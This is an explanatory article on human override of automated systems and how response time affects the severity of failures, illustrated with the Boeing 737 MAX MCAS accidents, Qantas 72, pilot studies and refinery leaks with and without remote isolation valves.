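# Human override of automated and AI systems, and its effect on how bad their failures are

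## What override authority is and how it bears on the severity of a failure

Human override is a person's intervention in the operation of an automated system. For example, a pilot disconnects the autopilot, a pharmacist refuses an order that the hospital's software proposes, a trader shuts down a program that is buying at the wrong price, or a caseworker cancels a decision that a scoring tool made a month earlier. Override authority is both the right and the practical ability to intervene. Designers and regulators count on it as a safeguard, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk. Whether override makes failures less harmful is a separate question from whether it makes them rarer, and the answer depends largely on how fast the harm grows and how long a person takes to act.

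### Four kinds of intervention

A *veto* rejects an automated decision before it takes effect. For example, if a stock-control program orders four hundred boxes of printer paper for an office of twelve, the manager can cancel the order before it reaches the supplier. A *stop* halts a process while it is running. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver who pauses her car's automatic parking to let a group of preschool children pass. In a *takeover*, the person does the task in place of the machine. In another of the paper's examples, the driver notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree and parks it herself. A *reversal* undoes an action that has already taken effect, as when a bank refunds a customer whom its software charged twice.

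Stopping an automated system is enough only if the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it does no further harm. A half-parked car can stop safely where it is, but anyone who disconnects an aircraft's autopilot in flight has to fly the aircraft. Taking over is therefore harder than stopping the system. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out that correcting a task takes someone as capable as the machine at that task, whereas aborting it takes only someone who can recognise an error. They classify human-machine arrangements by how much the person can change the outcome, and use the term "trivial monitoring" for those in which the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. They use "trivial" in a mathematical sense and acknowledge that the power to halt is still a crucial safety role.

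### The right to intervene and the practical ability

An employer or a statute can grant someone the right to intervene, but the ability to intervene requires information about what the system is doing, enough time, the competence to judge it, and a control that works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar list from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. The person needs causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it), self-control (they are attentive and free to act) and fitting intentions (they want to avert it). All four must hold at once, so a working stop button does not help someone who has not noticed the fault.

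Sterz and colleagues call the dead button a "pseudo-option", and they use the same term when the organisation disregards the person's input by default. They distinguish this from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Too little time can have the same effect as a dead button, because a person who has a fraction of a second to overwrite an output may not manage to press anything. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the European Commission takes a similar line in its draft guidelines on the AI Act, under which a system stays in the high-risk class if the person placed between it and its effects cannot in fact overturn the output.

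The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses case studies to challenge organisations' assumptions about human oversight, including the assumption that the person in charge of an automated system has adequate means to override it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change a jobseeker's category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The program's output was also hard to check against the individual case, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In another case, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, and its external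 advisory group lacked even the formal authority to alter how Ofqual applied it. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Competence is an older problem, which the EDPS traces to Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that nobody can follow the computer's decisions in real time, and that the operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Willingness matters too. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that correction. The participants showed no preference for the fair recommendations, and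 employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS picked these cases to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how often overseers fail. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed, since operators did catch the machine's errors in some studies.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, can keep a person from overriding a failing system even when they have every other advantage. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, the use of the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They explain that the bias becomes more likely the better the machine performs, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. This becomes a habit if nothing bad happens for a while, so people overseeing a nearly faultless system are the least likely to be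 watching when it fails.

The EDPS describes two experiments in which wrong recommendations made trained people less accurate. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written cases, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. This result weakens the case for the common proposal that automated systems should explain their recommendations to the people overseeing them. Field data are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could mean that they deferred to it or that it was usually right. Telling which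 would require data on how often officers followed the system when it was wrong.

### Severity, likelihood and time

Severity is how much harm a failure does, while likelihood is how often failures occur or lead to harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by its effect on both. Different kinds of intervention affect the two differently. A veto that comes in time prevents harm, so vetoes lower its likelihood. A stop or a takeover often comes after harm has begun and limits further harm. A reversal reduces harm that has already occurred.

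Where harm accumulates at a steady rate r, this gives a simple sum:

severity = r × (detection time + decision time + action time) + harm that continues after the stop − harm reversed

The three times in the bracket, for noticing the fault, deciding what to do and making the intervention take effect, add up to the person's response time. They roughly match the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The sum assumes that the intervention is right. A wrongful override, of a system that was working correctly, adds harm of its own.

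Suppose a fault in a company's payment software sends £2,000 a minute to the wrong accounts. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, 5 minutes to decide to shut the software down, and 1 minute to do it. In those 26 minutes, £52,000 goes to the wrong accounts. If the company then recovers 60% of the money, it loses £20,800. The table shows what happens when one part of the response changes. In the last row, nobody can intervene and the run ends by itself after eight hours.

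| Case | Minutes of wrong payments | Loss | Loss after recovering 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 26 | £52,000 | £20,800 |
| Detection in 5 minutes instead of 20 | 11 | £22,000 | £8,800 |
| A stop button that works instantly | 25 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| No override | 480 | £960,000 | £384,000 |

Almost any override, even a slow one, is better than none here. A faster override would save at most £2,000, because staff spend only one of the 26 minutes on the action itself. Earlier detection would save £30,000, nearly as much as recovering 60% of the original loss (£31,200). Automation bias increases the loss by delaying detection. The EDPS notes that when organisations review only a sample of a system's decisions after the event, the harm may already have happened by the time the reviewer sees an error, and nobody may ever look at the cases outside the sample.

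The other two terms are easy to forget. If the bank already holds three minutes' worth of payment instructions when the software stops, and cannot recall them, the original loss rises by £6,000 to £58,000. The recovery rate depends on whether the recipients still have the money and will return it, which is outside the software's control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for how far to automate work on software, treats reversibility as the most important property of an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools, cautions that restoring the system can leave its external effects in place, so those effects need to be measured separately.

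Assuming a constant rate of loss is also a simplification. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily because the fault spreads from one account to the next, the total loss grows with the square of the response time, so halving the response time cuts the loss to a quarter.

Some harm, such as a vessel bursting, happens all at once instead of accumulating. People can prevent it only if their response time is shorter than the time to harm, which runs from the start of the fault until nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Process engineers use a similar measure called process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in the glossary entry *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Operators have only part of this period to respond, because the alarm comes some way into it. Fire Engineering's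 *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, an article on nuclear accidents, accordingly splits the response into the time until a cue arrives, the time to diagnose the problem and choose a response, and the time to carry it out, and compares these with the total time available.

Suppose a vessel will burst ten minutes after a valve sticks. The alarm sounds at minute four, and the operator needs three minutes to diagnose the problem and two to open a relief line, so the vessel survives with a minute to spare. If the diagnosis takes five minutes, the vessel bursts before the relief line is open, and the override achieves nothing. A faster response in this case either prevents the whole loss or does not reduce it at all.

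Engineers therefore want a margin, and *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. For actions that operators must take by hand during a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for timed demonstrations rather than estimates on paper alone. Staff must carry out the actions as far as possible, and there must be proof that they can finish before the fire has its consequences. Operators can still fail even when they have enough time. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), credits an operator who answers a low-integrity safety alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10. If the harm is all or nothing, this assumes that the response fails at least one time in ten.

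In many accidents, how quickly a person responds affects both whether there is harm and how bad it is. For example, a driver who brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits the obstacle at a lower speed than if they had not braked.

### A model in which override changes only the chance of harm

The most explicit attempt to put automation and oversight into one equation treats all harm as if it were of the all-or-nothing kind. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a decision as

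expected loss = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. E[S|H] is the average severity of the harm when harm occurs. The equation assumes that harm occurs only when a failed output takes effect, and that the level of automation does not alter how often the system fails. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, P(H|F,A) is the probability that nobody blocks the output in time. This is useful because an organisation can measure how often its staff catch errors far more easily than it can measure harm.

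Srivastava and Sah illustrate the equation with a lender whose AI system processes 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss per application is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275. With human review that catches 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000, or $225. These figures are not based on data, but the structure of the equation is right for lending, because a reviewer who rejects a bad approval vetoes it and reduces the loss from that application to zero.

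The $50,000 is the same in both versions. Srivastava and Sah hold severity fixed when they derive the effect of automation on expected loss. In their estimates for the trading firm Knight Capital, kill switches likewise reduce the probability of the loss but not its size. In the payment fault, money has left the company whether staff stop the software after 11 minutes or after 26, so harm has occurred and the middle term is 1 in both cases. Because severity is fixed, the model gives the same loss for both, although the real losses are £22,000 and £52,000. The model therefore cannot represent how stopping a failure early reduces the loss.

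The definition of A makes the difficulty worse. Srivastava and Sah give a system three scores from 0 to 1, for who makes the decision, how weak the human power to override is, and how slowly people detect failures. A is the highest of the three. A system that decides alone scores 1 on the decision, so its A is 1 no matter how good its stop button is or how fast its alarms are. They defend this as a weakest-link principle, since any one of these weaknesses can lead to unchecked harm. That is reasonable when the override is a veto, but when it is a stop, taking the highest score hides the control that matters. If they had averaged the scores, an option they mention, instant detection and a perfect stop button would lower the same system's A to one third.

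Letting severity depend on A repairs the equation. The effect of a small increase in automation on expected loss is then

P(F) × [E[S|H,A] × ∂P(H|F,A)/∂A + P(H|F,A) × ∂E[S|H,A]/∂A]

where each ∂ expression is the rate at which the quantity changes as A rises. Srivastava and Sah have only the part before the plus sign. The part after it covers failures that do harm in any case but do more of it when people respond late, and the whole difference between 26 and 11 minutes of wrong payments lies there. They come close to saying so themselves. In discussing AI systems that take sequences of actions, they note that failures can compound before anyone detects them and so raise severity as well as the probability of harm, and they list the relation between severity and automation among their open questions.

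One could defend the original equation by applying it to single decisions, but this works only where a failure divides into many separate decisions of known size. The payment software fits if each wrong payment counts as a decision. Stopping it after 26 minutes of a possible 480 means that about 5% of the wrong payments go out, compared with about 2% if staff stop it after 11 minutes. The middle term falls, and the totals are correct. A leak from a tank doesn't divide into decisions. The spill is one harm, and its size depends on when an operator closes the valve.

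## The Boeing 737 MAX: the same fault on three flights

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both aircraft, a faulty sensor led a piece of flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened on the Indonesian aircraft the evening before its crash, but that crew cut power to the motor MCAS used and landed at their destination. Few accident records come this close to showing the same failure with and without a working override. The fullest account of the two Indonesian flights is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

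### How MCAS worked and how pilots could resist it

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Its angle, or trim, determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall when the pilots apply no force to the controls. The elevators, hinged to its rear edge, move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. On the 737 a single electric motor turns the stabiliser through a range of about 17 degrees. A gauge in the cockpit shows its position in units of one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

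Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to improve how the MAX handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle. Each of the two flight-control computers read the vane on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, so MCAS acted on one sensor. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, the computer made the motor turn the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. In a real high-angle manoeuvre, the reading would then fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its previous position.

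A vane stuck on a high reading breaks this sequence because the reading never falls. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with thumb switches on the control wheel, which drive the same motor, but that only reset the software. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again from wherever it was. According to KNKT, the design assumed that crews would use the thumb switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time. If a crew brought it only halfway back, the next nose-down movement would add to what remained of the last one.

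The thumb switches therefore reversed the last movement and delayed the next one. To stop MCAS altogether, a pilot had to cut power to the motor with either of two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. This also disabled the thumb switches, so the crew then had to trim by hand, using a wheel on the side of the centre console.

Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose falls. On other 737s this also interrupts any nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled the interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. Crews lost an override that they would have triggered without knowing what was wrong. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. MCAS itself moved the tail, whereas a collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend and mostly leaves the flying to them.

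### Three crews

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Left vane | 21° too high | 21° too high | 74.5°, against 15.3° on the right |
| Symptoms | Stall warning, conflicting speeds and altitudes, repeated nose-down trim | The same | The same |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Two, and a third in the spare seat | Two | Two |
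| Cutout switches | About 8 minutes after departure | Not used in the 9 minutes after MCAS first acted | About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted |
| Manual wheel | Worked | Not used | Crew could not trim with it |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | 189 killed | 157 killed |

Before Lion Air 043, mechanics in Denpasar had replaced the left vane with one that read 21 degrees too high, and their test did not reveal the error. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft left the ground and ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays, worked out that his were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold.

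The captain noticed that the stabiliser moved by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened three times, he treated it as a runaway stabiliser, an older kind of failure for which pilots memorise a procedure. He used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. A few minutes later he restored the power, but the nose-down trim came back almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

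This unplanned test is the strongest evidence in the case that the switches made the difference. The aircraft, the crew and the faulty vane were the same before and after, and only the power to the motor changed. The comparison with the next morning's flight is weaker, because the captain of 043 knew about the replaced vane and had a third pilot to help. Even with these advantages, he used the switches more than two minutes after his urgency call to air traffic control.

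After landing, he reported the conflicting speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, which the crew had put back to normal. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the speed and altitude readings and released the aircraft, and the successful override left the next crew no sign of the danger. A warning that the two vanes disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended this warning to be standard, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not.

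On Lion Air 610, MCAS first acted two minutes after take-off, when the flaps had fully retracted. In about ten seconds it moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS and gave them a working override for almost three minutes, though there is no indication that they knew it. The flaps were then retracted again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed.

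KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over the next five minutes. The crew responded to each one with the thumb switches, and the recorded trim stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units. The first officer had spent over a minute looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist and found it just before MCAS resumed. He now read it aloud while answering a series of heading changes from air traffic control. That checklist deals with faulty instruments and does not lead pilots to the cutout switches. The captain also called for an engineer who was on board to come to the cockpit.

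Then the captain asked the first officer to take control. MCAS ran for eight seconds, and the first officer trimmed back for only one second. Further short corrections followed, and within about 45 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, while certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording ended eight seconds later.

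The time available doesn't alone explain this loss, because the captain kept the aircraft flying for five minutes without stopping MCAS. He did so by reversing roughly as much stabilizer movement as it added. That took long presses on the thumb switches, which drive the motor at low speed when the flaps are up, while MCAS drove it at high speed. Uncorrected movement began to build up when the corrections became too short. A crew can keep control for a while by repeatedly reversing a fault's effects, but until they stop its source, any distraction or handover puts them at risk.

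Ethiopian 302 crashed even though its crew cut off MCAS's control of the stabiliser, and did so faster than the crew of Lion Air 043. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) puts the first nose-down movement at 05:40:00 and the first officer's call for the cutout switches at 05:40:35. The next automatic command did not move the stabiliser, so the switches worked, but they froze it at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS first moved it.

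The crew now needed the manual wheel, and about a minute later the first officer reported that it was not working. The likely reason is that pulling hard on the column to hold the nose up raises the elevators, which load the stabiliser and make it harder to turn. The load grows with speed, and the aircraft had reached its maximum operating speed with the engines still at take-off thrust. Near the end the crew briefly used the electric trim, which required power to the motor, and MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down again. In the severity equation given earlier, this is the harm that continues after the stop, and it was enough to destroy the aircraft.

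### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash to MCAS. Its probable cause statement, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, refers to repeated uncommanded nose-down inputs that followed from the false reading. Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX crash* (2022) reported that the head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to "disclose early and attentively" the problems with MCAS.

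The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) accepted the role of MCAS but considered the explanation incomplete. It published its comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. It proposed adding the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust to the probable cause, and criticised the airline for not preparing its pilots. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators also questioned the findings, according to Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised*.

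Much of the disagreement concerns a bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines after the Lion Air crash. It told crews to use the cutout switches, and a note added that they could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column. In the American view, a crew would have kept control if they had done this fully and reduced thrust. In the crew's defence, the note presented this step as optional and contained no warning that the trim wheel might be impossible to turn without it. The crew had about half a minute to work this out, with the stick shaker running and the two sides of the cockpit showing different speeds.

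Both accounts can be right, since one concerns why the crew needed to intervene and the other how well they did it. They also agree that the cutout switches could save the aircraft only if the crew had first brought it close to balance, and that using them too early removed the easiest way to do that. This agreement matters more for the design of overrides than the difference between the accounts. Sterz and colleagues' condition of causal power, that some available action would avert the harm, was met at the start of the emergency but may not have been a minute later.

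### A severity rating that assumed a quick pilot

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer rates how severe each possible failure would be. The rating determines how much protection the system needs. A failure rated "catastrophic" must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. The rules are looser for "major" failures, which reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload but which the crew can handle. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so the rules allowed it to result from the loss of one sensor.

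KNKT explains how Boeing arrived at this. In 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, Boeing's pilots tested two failures in a simulator, one in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could and one in which it ran for three seconds. Boeing also considered MCAS running until the pilot responded, and gave that case the same severity as the three-second one. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the column, and immediately trim away the remaining force. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure.

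Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and considered them consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. But the simulator sessions reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the false sensor reading that would cause it in service, so the pilots faced no stick shaker and no conflicting speeds or altitudes. The crew of Lion Air 610 had to deal with all of these before MCAS first acted.

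In 2016 Boeing raised MCAS's limit on stabiliser movement at low speed to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. It reassessed the failure and rated the low-speed case as minor, but left the overall rating at major because the high-speed case had hardly changed. Boeing judged that a three-second failure at low speed needed no new simulation because MCAS could not reach its new limit in that time. This reasoning assumes that the pilot stops the movement within three seconds. On Lion Air 610 the stabiliser moved at about a quarter of a degree per second. At that rate, a pilot who took ten seconds to react would face the full 2.5 degrees, compared with about 0.75 degrees after three seconds.

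In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report on the design and certification of the MAX. Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA about the slower response.

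Boeing therefore rated the failure as moderate because it assumed pilots would intervene quickly, and then used that rating to justify a single-sensor design that depended on them doing so. Carmakers make a comparable assumption when they rate how easily a driver could control a failure. The practice is reasonable if someone tests the assumed response time under realistic conditions. Here the one known test of a slower response contradicted the rating, and even on Lion Air 043, which landed safely, the crew took minutes to respond.

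The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 relies much less on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which makes the failure less likely. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this change alone would have prevented MCAS from activating on any of the three. Two other changes limit how bad the failure can be if it still happens. MCAS acts only once for each high-angle event, and it can never move the stabiliser too far for pilots to control the nose with the column alone, which is how Boeing's pilots had countered the failure in the original assessment.

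### Qantas 72: no switch, and no time to use one

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas 72, pitched down twice without any command from its pilots. In its 2011 report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to one of the aircraft's three air-data units, which was sending brief false spikes in angle of attack. The flight-control computers were supposed to filter out such spikes, but failed to do so when they came in one rare pattern, and the stall protection lowered the nose. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

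The A330's sidesticks send signals to computers, which move the elevators and can limit what the pilots ask for. The cockpit had no switch to turn off the stall protection alone. The crew could have shut down the faulty data unit, but no procedure at the time told them to do so for this fault, and they couldn't be sure which of the many warnings pointed to the cause. They did not know whether it would happen a third time. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for switching the unit off.

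Two of the three MAX flights crashed, killing everyone on board, even though the pilots had a switch that stopped the fault. The Qantas 72 pilots had no such switch but landed safely, although 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The outcomes differed because of how long each fault lasted and how high the aircraft was. Each false command on the Qantas A330 ended within about two seconds, and at 37,000 feet the aircraft had plenty of height to recover. On the MAX, MCAS repeated its command indefinitely and close to the ground.

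A cutout switch would not have prevented the injuries in the first dive either. Unbelted passengers hit the ceiling within a second or two, before any pilot could have noticed the fault, identified it and reached for a switch. The switch might have prevented the second dive, less than three minutes later, if the crew had known what to switch off. Only the design of the software or a fastened seat belt can protect people from harm as sudden as the first dive.

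### How often pilots manage malfunctions

Crashes give a skewed picture of how pilots use their power to intervene, because investigators study the flights on which intervention failed. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that the industry gathers large amounts of data on errors and almost none on successes. The pilots and controllers they interviewed said one reason is that people regard adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job and see nothing to report. The captain of Lion Air 043 also left his most important action out of the log, but he did so because he did not understand how the faults were connected.

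One figure for successes comes from observers who sat in on ordinary flights. According to a 2013 report by an FAA and industry working group, crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, and in most cases the recovery is seamless. Holbrook and Null, in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, set this against the common statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. They applied both percentages to ten years of worldwide jet operations, which comprised about 244 million flights and 388 accidents:

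(0.2 × 244 million) ÷ (0.8 × 388) = 48.8 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000

On this estimate, crews manage a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error. This weakens the argument that aviation would become safer simply by removing the people who make the errors, because that argument is based on the 310 accidents and not on the 48.8 million flights on which crews managed a malfunction.

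But managing a malfunction doesn't necessarily mean averting a crash. Airliners carry spare systems so that most single failures do little harm, and many of these flights would have ended safely if the crew had done nothing or if software had handled the fault. Nobody knows how many. If one in 157,000 managed malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, crews prevented about as many accidents as human error contributed to. If one in a thousand would have, crews prevented about 48,800 accidents. The ratio is compatible with either rate, so it doesn't show how much safety pilots add.

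The inputs are also rough. The observers' 20% may not hold for every airline, and 80% is the upper end of the published estimates. Flights also don't always fit into a single category. The crew of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS 21 times in a row before they lost control, but the flight would count only as an accident in this calculation.

The stick shaker, which went off on the MAX flights, can also go off in ordinary incidents on older 737s. Boeing's records, which KNKT reproduces, list 27 flights of 737s between 2001 and 2018 on which it went off. Eighteen turned back, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and the outcome of one is unknown. Only one of the 27, Lion Air 043, was a MAX. On the older models a false stall warning was a nuisance that crews had time to deal with, but on the MAX the false reading behind it could also set off MCAS.

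In a simulator, researchers can test this more directly by giving different crews the same failure. For *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues had 36 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Shortly before the descent, one of the hydraulic systems began to leak, which could also disconnect the autopilot. Six runs had two pilots throughout and six had only one. In the other six, one pilot rested out of sight and hearing and returned two minutes after the alert.

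All 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque, regardless of the number of pilots. Crews of two started the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, while the other two groups took about three times as long. For the group with a resting pilot, the two-minute absence explained most of the delay. Once pilots had opened the checklist, the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to complete it. The second pilot saved time mainly in diagnosing the fault, which is also where the crew of Lion Air 610 got stuck.

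Two of the pilots flying alone lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other was busy with checklists and let the aircraft descend 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes without actively flying it, although it stayed within his clearance. In one run with a resting pilot, the captain returned from rest, assumed the first officer had done part of the checklist, and skipped two items, including turning off an overheating pump. An extra person helps less if nobody tells them what has already been done.

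Kramer and colleagues conclude that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a major redesign of the automation. The results from this one failure only partly support that. The sample was small, and the differences were in delays, lapses and the pilots' own ratings of safety, not in actual harm. The leak was also a mild test, since the remaining hydraulic system could still power all the flight controls and the destination was close. The researchers acknowledge that the timing may have made the pilots' performance look better. A fault like the one on the MAX would have been harder for a pilot flying alone, who would have had to hold a heavy column while searching for a checklist.

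## Refineries and tank farms: leaks that could and could not be shut off remotely

Operators at a refinery or storage terminal often have an easier task than pilots, who must still fly the aircraft after disconnecting a faulty system. Many leaks stop once someone closes a valve between the liquid and the hole. But if the valve has only a handwheel, someone must walk into the vapour or the fire to turn it. Remote isolation means closing the valve from a safe place, usually the control room. It overrides a physical process more than a computer's decision, but the operator still has to notice the leak, decide what to do and act.

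Suppose a pipe leaks 50 kg of propane a second. If workers take 30 minutes to reach a handwheel, 90,000 kg escapes in that time. If an operator starts closing a remote valve after 2 minutes, 6,000 kg escapes before the valve begins to move. If the flow then falls evenly, another 1,500 kg escapes through a valve that takes a minute to close, or 125 kg through one that takes five seconds. After the valve closes, the propane left in the pipe between the valve and the hole still drains out.

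The damage also depends on when the vapour ignites. If it would have ignited after ten minutes, closing the valve after two may prevent the fire. If it ignites after one minute, the fire starts with 3,000 kg of fuel, and closing the valve a minute later only limits how much more feeds it.

*Remote Isolation of Process Equipment*, a 2024 study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, covers six accidents between 2005 and 2019 that grew worse because workers could not shut off a leak from a distance. At a Formosa Plastics plant in Texas, advancing vapour forced operators back from the manual valves and the local pump controls. At the KMCO chemical plant, also in Texas, workers went into the vapour and stopped the flow by closing valves by hand, but more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of isobutylene had already escaped. The cloud exploded, killing one operator and seriously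 burning another and a supervisor. A powered valve stood just upstream of the leak, but nobody could operate it from the blast-resistant control room.

More time does not necessarily allow workers to stop a leak by hand. The CSB also describes a 1994 leak at the Associated Octel plant in England, where almost two hours passed before the vapour ignited. Workers tried several times to isolate the leak, but the manual valves were too hard to reach.

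### Deer Park: thirty minutes without an alarm

On the morning of 17 March 2019, Tank 80-8 at the Intercontinental Terminals Company's site in Deer Park, Texas, held about 70,300 barrels of naphtha, a petrol ingredient, mixed with butane. A pump had been circulating the mixture overnight. According to the CSB's *Storage Tank Fire at Intercontinental Terminals Company, LLC (ITC) Terminal* (2023), the pressure at the pump's outlet began to rise slowly at about 7:25 a.m., although nobody had changed anything. At about 9:30 the pump's seal failed and the mixture began to escape.

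The control system recorded a falling tank level and, by 9:44, an outflow of more than 388 barrels an hour. No alarm sounded, because the pressure alarm was set to sound at 130 psi and at zero, and the reading stayed between 75 and 84 psi. The control room operator was not watching the tank because nothing was being loaded or unloaded. There was no gas detector near the pump, although a hazard review team had recommended gas detection in 2014. The vapour ignited at 10:00:46, about half an hour after the seal failed.

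By then the tank had lost roughly 200 barrels, about 0.3% of its contents, so closing it off at that point would have isolated most of the fuel that could burn. The pump stopped at 10:01 without a command, but liquid kept running out through the broken seal. Tank 80-8 had no remotely operated valve. The company was fitting motor-driven valves as it took tanks out of service for inspection, and Tank 80-8's next inspection was due in November 2022.

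Twelve of the other fourteen tanks did have motor-driven valves. The CSB found that the fire disabled these valves almost at once by cutting power to the control system's communications, and the valves were not built to close by themselves. Staff could not reach the manual valves through the flames. The fire spread across the shared containment area and burned for three days, destroying all fifteen tanks and causing more than $150 million in property damage. Nobody was hurt, but a containment wall broke and about 20 million gallons of product, foam and contaminated water reached nearby waterways.

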